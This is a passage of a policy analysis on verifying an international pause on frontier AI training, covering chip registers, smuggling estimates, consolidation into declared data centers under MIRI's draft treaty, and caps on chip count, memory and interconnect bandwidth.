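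The satellite limit would become inadequate quite early in a pause. At the start, repeating Grok 4's run within a year would take about 40,000 H100-equivalents. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, 10,000 would be enough after 15 months, and the violator's site could be too small for satellites to find reliably. With MIRI's more pessimistic assumption about chip speed, this would happen after five months.

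For smaller sites, the register would depend mainly on records and informants. MIRI's draft agreement would require monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the satellite detection limit. Five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers, who might know of a site that satellites could not detect.

A pause that also restricted AI research would need an even more thorough census. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that usage checks can cover only the chips that governments monitor, and that running a model takes relatively few chips. To be confident that nobody was using a capable model for forbidden research, governments would have to monitor nearly every cluster that could run one.

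### The paper trail

Fithian is more optimistic. He told Nautilus that AI chips are so expensive that they leave long paper trails when companies make them, sell them and write them off. He argues that a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will tell the tax authority, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. In Mint, Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday concede that it may be impossible to detect one computer training a small model, but they see the scale of a frontier run as a safeguard.

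The sums involved support this. In the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost nearly $1.8 billion. Few private buyers could spend that much without leaving a trace in a bank's or supplier's records. Surprisingly, only two of the eight proposals include financial intelligence.

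The tax argument works best for companies in countries that take part in the agreement. Armies and ministries do not claim tax deductions, and the records for a smuggled chip may lead only to a shell company. The argument from scale also weakens as better methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. That may be true of recorded chips, but it is doubtful once smuggled chips are included. If Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is right, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, which may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million. Either way, a violator would need only a small fraction of OpenAI's hardware.

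Recent prosecutions show that investigators can trace exported chips through shipping and payment records, but sometimes only months or years after the shipments. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, describes two such cases in California. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people over exports of Nvidia chips to China that had allegedly begun in October 2022. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a server business over alleged shipments worth more than $300 million.

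Delays like these would matter less if a census took place before the pause began. Governments could examine all the records at once instead of waiting for a tip, and catching a repeat smuggler would also expose earlier shipments, as Epoch AI notes. Once the pause was in force, 100,000 chips could finish a training run in five months, so a three-year investigation would be too slow to stop them.

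### Smuggled chips

Publicly alleged cases of diversion through 2025 total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet ruled on most of them, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case, for example, explicitly claim that only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers arrived there.

Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. It gets about 530,000 H100-equivalents from known diversions and about 700,000 from the number of sellers in China and how much they trade. Combining the two gives its median estimate of 660,000. The results are close, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and officials have uncovered between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with 25% as its central figure, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at similar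 rates.

Smuggling also appears to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, when more of the smuggled chips were from the powerful Blackwell generation. For 2024, the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 physical chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock on offer implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though they warned that the data were probably unreliable.

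Open records capture only a small part of this trade. C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit networks, searched trade data from 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the amount in the Supermicro case (C4ADS, 2026). In six months of Chinese procurement records, it found universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

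Barnett worries that smuggled chips may be missing from the records a census would depend on. But Nvidia sold these chips before they were diverted, so its files should still list their serial numbers, along with the name of a buyer who no longer has them. Smuggled chips may also make up much of the million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. If China declared its smuggled chips, the United States could check their serial numbers against Nvidia's list.

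Owners of smuggled chips in China might be willing to declare them, since selling these chips is legal there. They would have more to fear from the United States, which could cut them off from further supplies or prosecute the people who helped them. An amnesty for everyone who declared by a certain date might bring many smuggled chips into the register, but the American government would have to let some smugglers go unpunished.

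### Military sites, outside states and stockpiles

Governments may hold many AI chips in military data centers and refuse to let foreign inspectors in. There is no public estimate of how many chips these sites contain. Barnett points out that this is a problem even for an honest government, which would have to prove to its rivals that its military sites held no significant undeclared computing power.

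A partial solution would be to count military chips without inspecting them. The government would declare their serial numbers, and the chips would count towards its limit as though they could be used to violate the pause. Other governments could compare the declared total with the site's power supply and cooling, which limit how many chips can run there. They still wouldn't know what the chips were doing, so the limit would have to be low enough to be safe even if the army were training a model.

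States outside the agreement would not have to declare their chips. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 10%, other countries have about 18%, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents. American companies own some of these chips and could declare them wherever they are. For the rest, the parties would need help from the host governments. The United States has already sought such help with export controls. In 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Fortune (2025) reported that the Malaysian trade minister had formed a task force to tighten the rules. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might work against a few uncooperative states, but not if they had acquired a large number of chips.

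Governments that expected a pause might also buy chips in advance and keep them out of the register. At recent rates of production, they could build a dangerous stockpile quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments averaged about 22,000 H100-equivalents a day in the third quarter of 2026, so 100,000 H100-equivalents is less than five days of output from one supplier.

Before negotiations on a pause begin, governments could require chipmakers to report every sale by serial number, to discourage a last-minute rush to buy. Anyone who bought chips during the talks would then be on record as their owner. Buyers would also know that inspectors would probably check the newest chips first, because those are the most powerful and have the most recent records.

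## Gathering chips into declared data centers

Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they have to be able to reach it and keep watching it to stop its owner from misusing it. They could not do this in tens of thousands of separate server rooms. The most detailed plan for bringing the chips together is Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), an annotated draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so.

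### What Article V would require

Article V would cover any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a cluster as chips that are in one place, are in machines whose links carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or work together on a task. A building with two servers of eight H100s each would therefore not be covered, but one with three such servers would be, as would a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

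Each government would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its covered clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. It would then update the list every 90 days. Anyone moving chips later would need approval and would have to give 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. In an emergency, a government could move chips first and report the move afterwards. Owners could not split up a cluster to get under the limit, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

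The declared facilities would have to be few enough to monitor and easy to reach, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If there were too many, the coordinating body could tell a government to consolidate further. The draft doesn't give a number for "too many", so this clause could become a formality or a source of constant argument.

Governments would also "aim to avoid" keeping AI chips in the same facilities as ordinary computers, apart from the machines that AI chips need to work. Mixed sites make it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. But they are common today, and Scher and colleagues concede that separating the chips from other computers might be more trouble than monitoring them together. Owners might want to separate them anyway, to keep foreign inspectors away from customers' unrelated data.

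Companies would keep ownership of their chips. A large data center could stay where it is, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

### Who would be in charge

A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the work, with one division for tracking chips and another for checking their use. Its head, the Director-General, could lower the 16-chip limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China. Both countries would run their own verification efforts and receive everything the technical body learned. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could take part through a separate arrangement. It already accepts nuclear inspections under such an arrangement,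 without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The council would decide by consensus, which is a serious weakness because it gives a veto to the United States and China, the two governments most able to break the agreement. A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access within 24 hours, but the United States could block an inspection on American soil and China could block one on Chinese soil. Either could also veto a request for further consolidation. Both would probably insist on this veto before signing.

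The version on the book's website has the same 120-day deadline but gives the work to an international agency. The agency's council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could approve an inspection by simple majority. This would make inspections harder to block, but the agreement would probably be harder to negotiate. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement keeps the 16-chip limit and the council of two. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the agreement under the same title in July 2026, still noting that governments lacked the political will for it.

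### What earlier treaties show

Arms control offers precedents for most of these steps. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each other inventories of their largest warships. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, provided for an exchange of coordinates and site diagrams. It also banned intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites, which made monitoring easier. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

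Scher and colleagues stress that these precedents show such measures are feasible but don't show they would be effective for AI. The warships and missiles belonged to governments, whereas most AI chips belong to companies. The closest parallel is probably a 1998 American law that made private firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But none of these treaties made thousands of private owners hand over working equipment within four months.

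### How much could stay where it is

No one has published a figure for the share of chips in large sites. Barnett says only that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of computing capacity. The 15% that Epoch AI has located is a minimum.

The five American hyperscalers own 71% of capacity. If 90% of their chips and half of everyone else's are in sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, those sites hold 78% of the stock. With less favourable assumptions of 75% and 30%, they hold 62%. Roughly 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could then stay in place, and the other 4 to 8 million would be in smaller sites. The assumed shares are guesses, but a census could quickly replace them with actual figures.

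An appendix to the MIRI draft sets out a schedule that starts with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Usually stay in place |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Not specified |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Move to a secured facility |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Move to a secured facility |

The last row contradicts Article V, which would give governments only 120 days for every cluster above the limit. If every government missed that deadline, nobody could tell the honest ones from those that were stalling. The appendix's staged schedule is more realistic, but it would give cheats more time to hide their chips.

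Even at the large sites, inspectors would have to control the gates from the first day, so that nobody could drive chips away before the count. A post staffed around the clock takes about five people. With one post at the gate and another in the control room, the 335 data centers in Pilz and Heim's low estimate would need more than 3,000 inspectors. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates jointly monitored gates and fences as highly feasible but allows up to two years to get them ready. Counting the chips by their identifiers might take up to a year. Governments would need to start this work well before the agreement took effect, as the MIRI draft recommends.

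### Moving the rest

To move a cluster, its owner would first stop the work running on it and copy the data elsewhere. Inspectors would record the serial numbers before technicians shut the machines down, drained any liquid coolant and unplugged the cables. The inspectors would then seal the crates and travel with them to make sure no chips were removed or swapped on the way. At the other end, technicians would install, reconnect and test everything.

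Transporting the chips is the easy part of gathering them. If clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents contain a million H100s in total, in eight-chip servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, the servers would weigh around 16,000 tonnes altogether. Moving them in 120 days would take only about 13 truckloads a day worldwide, even with the trucks half empty.

Power and cooling are much harder to provide. A million H100s need about a gigawatt, nearly as much as Infobae reports for the entire Texas site where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Newer chips also limit the choice of building, because a rack of 72 Blackwell chips weighs well over a tonne, needs liquid cooling and draws many times the power of an ordinary server rack.

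The fastest known project of this kind took almost exactly as long as Article V allows. xAI says it built its first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days in Memphis in 2024. It installed the chips in an empty factory and used gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power. Housing a million chips in the same time would take ten such projects at once.

A chip in storage needs no cooling and hardly any power, so governments could collect the small clusters in guarded warehouses within 120 days and install them later, if at all. Meanwhile, the owners, such as universities, could use chips in the large data centers, where the pause on frontier training would have freed a lot of capacity.

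The number of sites would remain a problem. If small clusters held a million H100-equivalents and averaged 100 each, they would be spread over 10,000 sites. At two days per site, visiting them all in 120 days would take about 170 teams of inspectors working without a break. The deadline therefore seems realistic for declaring the large sites and, with good records, for putting most small clusters into storage. It is too short for reinstalling those clusters or finding every group of 20 or 30 chips.

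### Where to put the chips and who should run them

If 20 million H100-equivalents were split among sites of a million each, inspectors would have only 20 sites to watch, but any one of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in 15 days. With 40,000 at each site, repeating the run at one site would take a year, but inspectors would have 500 sites to watch. Power companies also usually commit electricity more readily to several smaller sites than to one that needs gigawatts, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter. A reasonable compromise would be to leave existing large sites alone, move small clusters into medium-sized sites, and build nothing bigger than what already exists.

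Keeping chips in their home country makes them quicker to gather and cheaper to use, and the government does not have to trust a foreign host. Moving them to a third country would put them out of that government's immediate reach. The Iran nuclear deal is a precedent. Iran shipped most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and could not simply take it back when the deal broke down. But unlike uranium, which can be stored in a container, working chips need a power station's worth of electricity. The host could also seize them.

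The host country also has to be safe. The United Arab Emirates hopes to become a world center for AI, but Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that at the start of summer 2026, Iranian drones and missiles were making data center construction there difficult and dangerous. A third country might make sense for chips in storage, or for those of small states that could not run a secure site alone, but the United States seems very unlikely to send most of its AI capacity abroad.

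The owner's staff know the equipment and can keep trade secrets within the company. But they also live under the government that might order a violation, and they might obey. International staff would be more likely to refuse or raise the alarm, but few people can run such a site, and most of them already work for the companies involved. The owner's staff could operate the machines while international staff controlled the gates, the cameras and any change to the cabling, which would require far fewer international specialists.

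How often inspectors need to be present depends on the size of the site. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, a forbidden run could start and finish between monthly visits. At a site with 40,000, a visit every three months would leave at least nine months to respond. The MIRI draft would require inspectors on site continuously, at least at first, but would allow less access at military and other sensitive facilities. Other industries already have on-site inspectors. The American nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses may operate only when government inspectors are present.

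### Could a government seize the chips?

The main objection to consolidation is that it completes some of the steps a violator would need to take. A million chips scattered over 10,000 server rooms are useless for a frontier training run, but the same chips in a few large halls with power, cooling and technicians would be ready for one as soon as someone connected them. The government would also have an exact list of the chips it owned and their locations, along with legal powers over the sites. If collecting the chips takes the four months that Article V allows, consolidation could cut breakout time by as much.

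For most chips, however, the danger of seizure already exists. The American government could already take over Google's largest data centers, and placing inspectors there would not make that easier. The objection is strongest for small clusters, but storing them without their cables and switches would largely address it, because a violator would first have to find space and power for them.

Leaving chips scattered also carries a risk, because a government could gather them in secret. If the chips are already in declared data centers, a government that violates the pause can resume training sooner, but other governments will see it happening. Whether consolidation is the better option depends on how quickly those governments can act.

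Scher and colleagues consider the objection that a government could break out of the agreement too quickly if its chips still existed. They accept that destroying the chips and their supply chain might stretch breakout time to a decade or more, but they believe that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement should be enough, and that permitted AI is too useful to give up. Concentrated chips are also easier for others to disable, which could deter a violation. The draft agreement would allow sabotage, seizure or military strikes as a last resort.

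This threat may be credible against a small state, but it is much less credible between the United States and China, because each would have to be willing to attack a nuclear power within days. The draft also includes a gentler option, a mechanism on the chips that lets the Executive Council switch them off remotely. Nobody has built one that would withstand a determined government, and if the council had to agree unanimously, the violator could veto its use.

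Another way to slow a seizure is to divide a site into separate halls without fast links between them. If 400,000 H100-equivalents were split across ten such halls, each hall alone would need a year to repeat Grok 4's training run, but all ten linked together would need only five weeks. The protection lasts only until new cables are laid between the halls. No public test has measured how long that takes, and a government could buy the cables in advance.

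Split control would mean that neither the owner nor the inspectors could reconnect or restart the chips alone. Britain and the United States used this arrangement for the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England around 1960, which could be launched only if a British and an American officer both took part. The system worked in daily use, but neither government ever tried to override the other, so it was never tested against a seizure. A lock on a data center would also have to resist engineers who could work on it for weeks with nobody there to stop them.

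Other governments would notice if a government expelled foreign inspectors and seized the chips, but that warning might not be enough for them to stop it. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in 1994, and the IAEA monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods at one site, Yongbyon. In December 2002, North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. The world knew within days. North Korea then extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to prevent that test and failed, whereas they would have only about two weeks to respond to the seizure of a million connected AI chips.

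The value of an alarm therefore depends on the response that governments have prepared in advance. Without a credible response, the safest course is to keep most of the consolidated chips unconnected or in storage, so that a violator who seized them would still need months of visible work to get them running.

### Signs that consolidation is failing

Some warning signs would suggest that owners or governments are keeping chips out of the declared sites. Others would suggest preparations for a seizure.

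- The gap between the makers' sales records and the register stops shrinking before the census has explained it.
- Many owners report clusters of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, or sell servers in small lots shortly before a deadline.
- Emergency transfers, which need no advance notice, become routine, or unusually many chips break or disappear on the way to a declared site.
- A government reclassifies commercial data centers as military ones, or keeps postponing moves because the new site supposedly lacks power.
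- Inspectors wait longer for visas or at the gate, and the council rejects challenge inspections in one country again and again.
- A site that only runs finished models orders far more switches and optical cable than it needs.
- Soldiers or government engineers replace the owner's staff.

Most of these could have an innocent explanation, particularly in the first few months. Under the MIRI draft, a government that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. A site with a million connected chips could repeat a third of Grok 4's training run in those five days, so inspectors there would need the power to halt suspicious work while they waited for an answer.

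## Limiting cluster size and the links between chips

A million chips in a declared data center could begin a forbidden training run quickly because fast cables already join them. Requiring the owner to remove or slow those links would hinder training much more than inference. Nobody checks the cables at undeclared sites, so an agreement would have to limit how much hardware each of those sites may have.

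### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually divide a training run among groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. At each step, every group calculates its own adjustments to the weights, called gradients. The groups then average these so that the copies stay identical.

Each weight, or parameter, in the model has one gradient. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a group has to send 2 terabytes of gradients and receive the same amount back. This exchange takes 40 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second, a common speed in AI data centers. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection, it takes about 4.4 hours. If the run has 100,000 steps, the exchanges take less than seven weeks in total on the faster link and about 50 years on the slower one.

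Even 40 seconds is too long for a frontier developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that each training step took about six seconds when Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Developers avoid the delay by using many links at once. A group of 128 H100s with a 400-gigabit link for each chip could exchange the 2 terabytes in about a third of a second.

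### Why running a model needs less traffic

The weights of a finished model no longer change, so its copies have nothing to exchange. The chips within a group still need fast links, because a large model does not fit on one chip. But only the users' requests and the model's answers have to enter or leave the group. Text takes up little space, because a model handles it as tokens (words or parts of words) that need only about two bytes each.

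Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 H100s needs 131 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction to train Llama 3.1, but about 85 kilobytes per second to run it. This difference, a factor of 1.5 million, would be smaller for training methods designed for slow links.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, connected two servers, each with two of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes. Image generation sent the most data of the inference tasks, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would therefore have allowed all the inference they tested but made the training runs impractically slow.

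Measurements of four chips running small models are weak evidence about a hall of 100,000 chips. Commercial services also split their models across many more chips, which might change the traffic. But the gap is so wide that a limit would be possible even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

At 1 megabit per second, the strictest bandwidth limit anyone has proposed, loading Llama 3.1 onto the chips would take 75 days. Operators would therefore need short periods of fast access, perhaps once every two days, and inspectors would have to make sure that operators used these periods only for loading models.

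### A cap on the number of chips

The simplest limit is in Article V of the MIRI draft, which would leave sites of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Scher and colleagues chose a number few individuals would ever exceed, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also allows up to 25 gigabits per second between separate groups of chips, which is more than almost any home connection can carry.

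This is much stricter than the reporting rule that the United States had until January 2025. That rule, part of President Biden's executive order on AI, covered clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, over 6,000 times as many as MIRI would allow.

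Owners could comply without modifying their chips, by removing surplus servers or replacing the equipment that links two small sites with something slower. An inspector could confirm compliance by counting the chips, reading their model numbers and tracing the network cables. But inspectors would rarely visit such small sites, so enforcing the cap would depend on the same records and informants as the register.

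The cap also gets weaker as training methods improve. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run. On MIRI's more pessimistic assumptions, they need two years. If methods become three times more efficient each year, then after two years the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in under seven months instead of five years. To keep the time at five years, governments would have to lower the cap to fewer than two H100s by then, and to less than one a year later.

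Improving an existing model could be quicker still. The draft sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that existed before the agreement. An unmonitored site with 16 H100s could reach that limit in six months. After a ninefold gain in efficiency, it could do the equivalent work in 20 days.

Software could help keep small installations small. In March 2026, a draft American export rule would have required buyers of small installations abroad to use software that prevents the chips from joining a larger cluster. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft that month.

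The software might have stopped companies from quietly combining several small orders, but it would have done little against a government. The owner of the machines it runs on can alter or remove it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin admit that this would make their own monitoring software trivial to fool. A pause that relied on such software would also need inspectors to check that the software was still there, which would defeat the purpose of leaving small sites unmonitored.

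### A cap on memory

MIRI's original cap counted only computing speed, so a violator could evade it by spreading thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and linking them over the internet. The draft already banned this, but the owner of any one site could deny being part of a larger training run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore reports a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per unmonitored site, the amount in 16 H100s.

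Training a model takes much more memory than running it. During training, the chips have to store the weights, the gradients and some running totals, which conventionally take about 16 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters. The same memory could hold a finished model of 640 billion parameters at two bytes each. A memory cap therefore limits the size of model a site can train by itself, while still letting it run a much larger one.

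MIRI estimates that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across many small sites and would force a violator to use five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

The memory limit would make the biggest difference for chips with a lot of memory but low speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100, but only about 15% of the H100's speed. An unmonitored site could have more than 100 H20s under the speed limit alone, but only 13 under the memory limit. China might object that the memory limit affects its chips more than American ones. The newest Blackwell chips have 288 gigabytes each, so an unmonitored site could keep only four.

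The memory is in the same package as the processor, and removing it would destroy the chip. Firmware could disable part of it, but the owner might be able to switch it back on. For chips already installed, the practical way to comply is to keep fewer at each site. Inspectors could easily check compliance, because they can tell how much memory a chip has from its model number.

### Fixed sets

A declared data center has far too many chips for either of these caps, so the limit there has to apply to the links between chips. A fixed set is a group of chips that communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The idea comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which proposed that manufacturers build chips in such sets. Scher and Thiergart adapt it to chips already in use and suggest sets of 128, which is enough to run big models efficiently.

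Technicians would remove the fast cables between sets and route each set's outside traffic through a device that limits its speed. The device could have a physical switch with a slow position for inference and a fast one for loading models, so a camera could record which was in use. Ordinary network switches can also limit speeds through their settings, but the owner could change them back. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years.

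Manufacturers could make the limit more permanent by leaving the outside links off new circuit boards or by building locks into the chips. But Ansari cites an estimate that the most ambitious locks would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. Such locks would be of little use for the chips that exist when a pause begins.

Inspectors would use cameras and surprise visits to check the cables and the limiting devices. They would also have to open some servers to look for hidden network cards and radio equipment, because even a wireless link at 5G phone speeds might be enough for some kinds of training. A metal enclosure around each set could block radio signals. None of this would require access to the owner's data or model weights, so companies should find it easier to accept.

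Rival governments might not trust each other's equipment. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system, suggests that each side could build its own limiter, with the two installed one after the other. All traffic would have to pass through both, so a secret weakness in one would not be enough to get around the limit.

Proposals differ widely on how slow the outside links should be. The last column shows how long one exchange of gradients would take for the model with 1 trillion parameters.

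| Proposal | Chips per set | Limit on outside traffic | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 1 megabit per second | 6 months |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 (in their test) | 8 megabits per second | 23 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |

Lucid Computing allows a thousand times as much traffic as Scher and Thiergart, partly because its sets use newer chips and have to handle many images. To compensate, it would send each request to a randomly chosen set, so that one set could not easily pass its results to another specific set. The company estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's would still take at least 350 times as long as on ordinary links. That estimate should carry little weight for now, because it comes from an AI-generated analysis and the company had not built or tested the system when it published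 the design.

Scher and Thiergart aim to slow training about a hundredfold. A million H100-equivalents would then take four years instead of 15 days to repeat Grok 4's training run, the same delay as retiring 99% of them would cause. The owner would keep all the chips and could still use them for text inference. But as with a site divided into separate halls, the protection would last only until someone replaced the cables.

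A fixed set also does not prevent training inside it. A set of 128 H100s would take about 300 years to repeat Grok 4's run, but it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months. An agreement that bans only frontier-sized runs could rely heavily on fixed sets. Under MIRI's much lower limit, inspectors would also have to check what each set was running.

The limits would also inconvenience owners. Under Lucid Computing's design, a model inside a set could not search the web or run code directly. It would have to send its request to a machine outside the set and wait for the result to come back as a new request. This seems manageable for a chatbot but could be a serious nuisance for research.

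### Training over slow links

All three limits would be somewhat less effective if developers learned to train large models over slow connections. In the general approach, known as distributed training, each group of chips works alone for many steps and then exchanges a compressed version of what has changed. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024, groups could exchange updates about a hundred times less often than in ordinary training. The best comparable tests involved models of around a billion parameters, and the results were slightly worse than those of ordinary training with the same amount of computing.

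The models have since become much larger. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet in a project published in 2026. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, training a model of that size on about 2.3 trillion tokens would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating Grok 4's run would take 500 times that much computing. Public projects have thus come fairly close to the strictest proposal's limit but remain far below the frontier.

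It is harder to say how much efficiency these methods lose. In one of the better-documented projects, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across several countries in 2024. According to figures collected by Lucid Computing, the chips achieved 36–41% of their rated speed, compared with 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in Meta's data centers, so the slow links seem to have wasted little of the chips' time. But these figures do not measure how much the model learned from each operation, and the loss could be larger for a model that does not fit within one group.

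How well the 16-chip cap works depends on the size of the forbidden run. A violator would need 2,500 sites of 16 H100s to repeat Grok 4's run in a year, even with no losses. MIRI expects that a frontier run under the memory cap would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report it. Such a run would be very hard to keep secret. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only five sites for a year, and five small server rooms in different cities would attract little attention.

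Barnett suggests several responses, such as lowering the cap or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a lower cap would bring many more laboratories and small businesses under inspection, and a skilled violator could disguise the traffic. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that distributed training methods encourage people to split up their computing to stay below legal thresholds. Governments would therefore need to find and register most of the chips, even if each site looked harmless.

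Limits inside declared data centers should hold up better, because inspectors can measure the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a common low-communication method on their four chips. It cut the data sent between the servers by 99%, from 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which their monitor detected easily. However, they made only a basic attempt to evade it, and a government would try much harder.

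A bigger problem is that some training hardly needs these exchanges. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve existing models, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary inference from outside. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether a limit on links would prevent this kind of training. If it would not, a violator could still make an existing model considerably more dangerous, even if fixed sets stopped it from building a new frontier model.

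Scher and Thiergart expect training to keep needing more traffic than inference, but they accept that governments may have to change the limit as methods improve. Equipment with an adjustable limit would avoid the cost of replacing the hardware in every hall. However, a violator could change the setting, so the inspectors would need to control it jointly with the owner.

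## Choosing which workloads stay allowed

Slow links make large training runs impractical, but the chips can still do a lot of other work, some of which would help to build the next model. An agreement therefore also needs to list what the remaining chips may be used for. So far, such lists exist only in proposals.

### Public inference and scientific simulation

The main proposals would all let the public keep using existing models. Barnett says this is because today's systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to look for prohibited uses, such as work on biological weapons, or verify that chips ran only approved models.

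It is less safe to leave inference unrestricted if a pause begins later, because existing models will be more capable. Under Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China would pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Governments could hardly let anyone run such a capable model for any purpose.

Open models limit what an approved list can achieve. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so people could keep running them anywhere. A list would work best in declared data centers, where the largest and newest models run.

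Scientific simulation, such as weather forecasting or modelling the flow of air over a wing, needs no AI model, but an owner might pass off a training run as a simulation. The MIRI draft would let inspectors restrict a chip's numerical precision to tell the two apart. Many simulations use 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so a chip locked to 64 bits would be very slow at training. Simulations that use lower precision would need an exemption.

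### Small and narrow training runs

Scientists also train AI models of their own, for instance to predict how a drug will behave. The MIRI draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a pre-agreement model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

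At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days. The ban starts below the training compute of some models that already existed when the draft appeared, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold that low partly to leave room for better methods.

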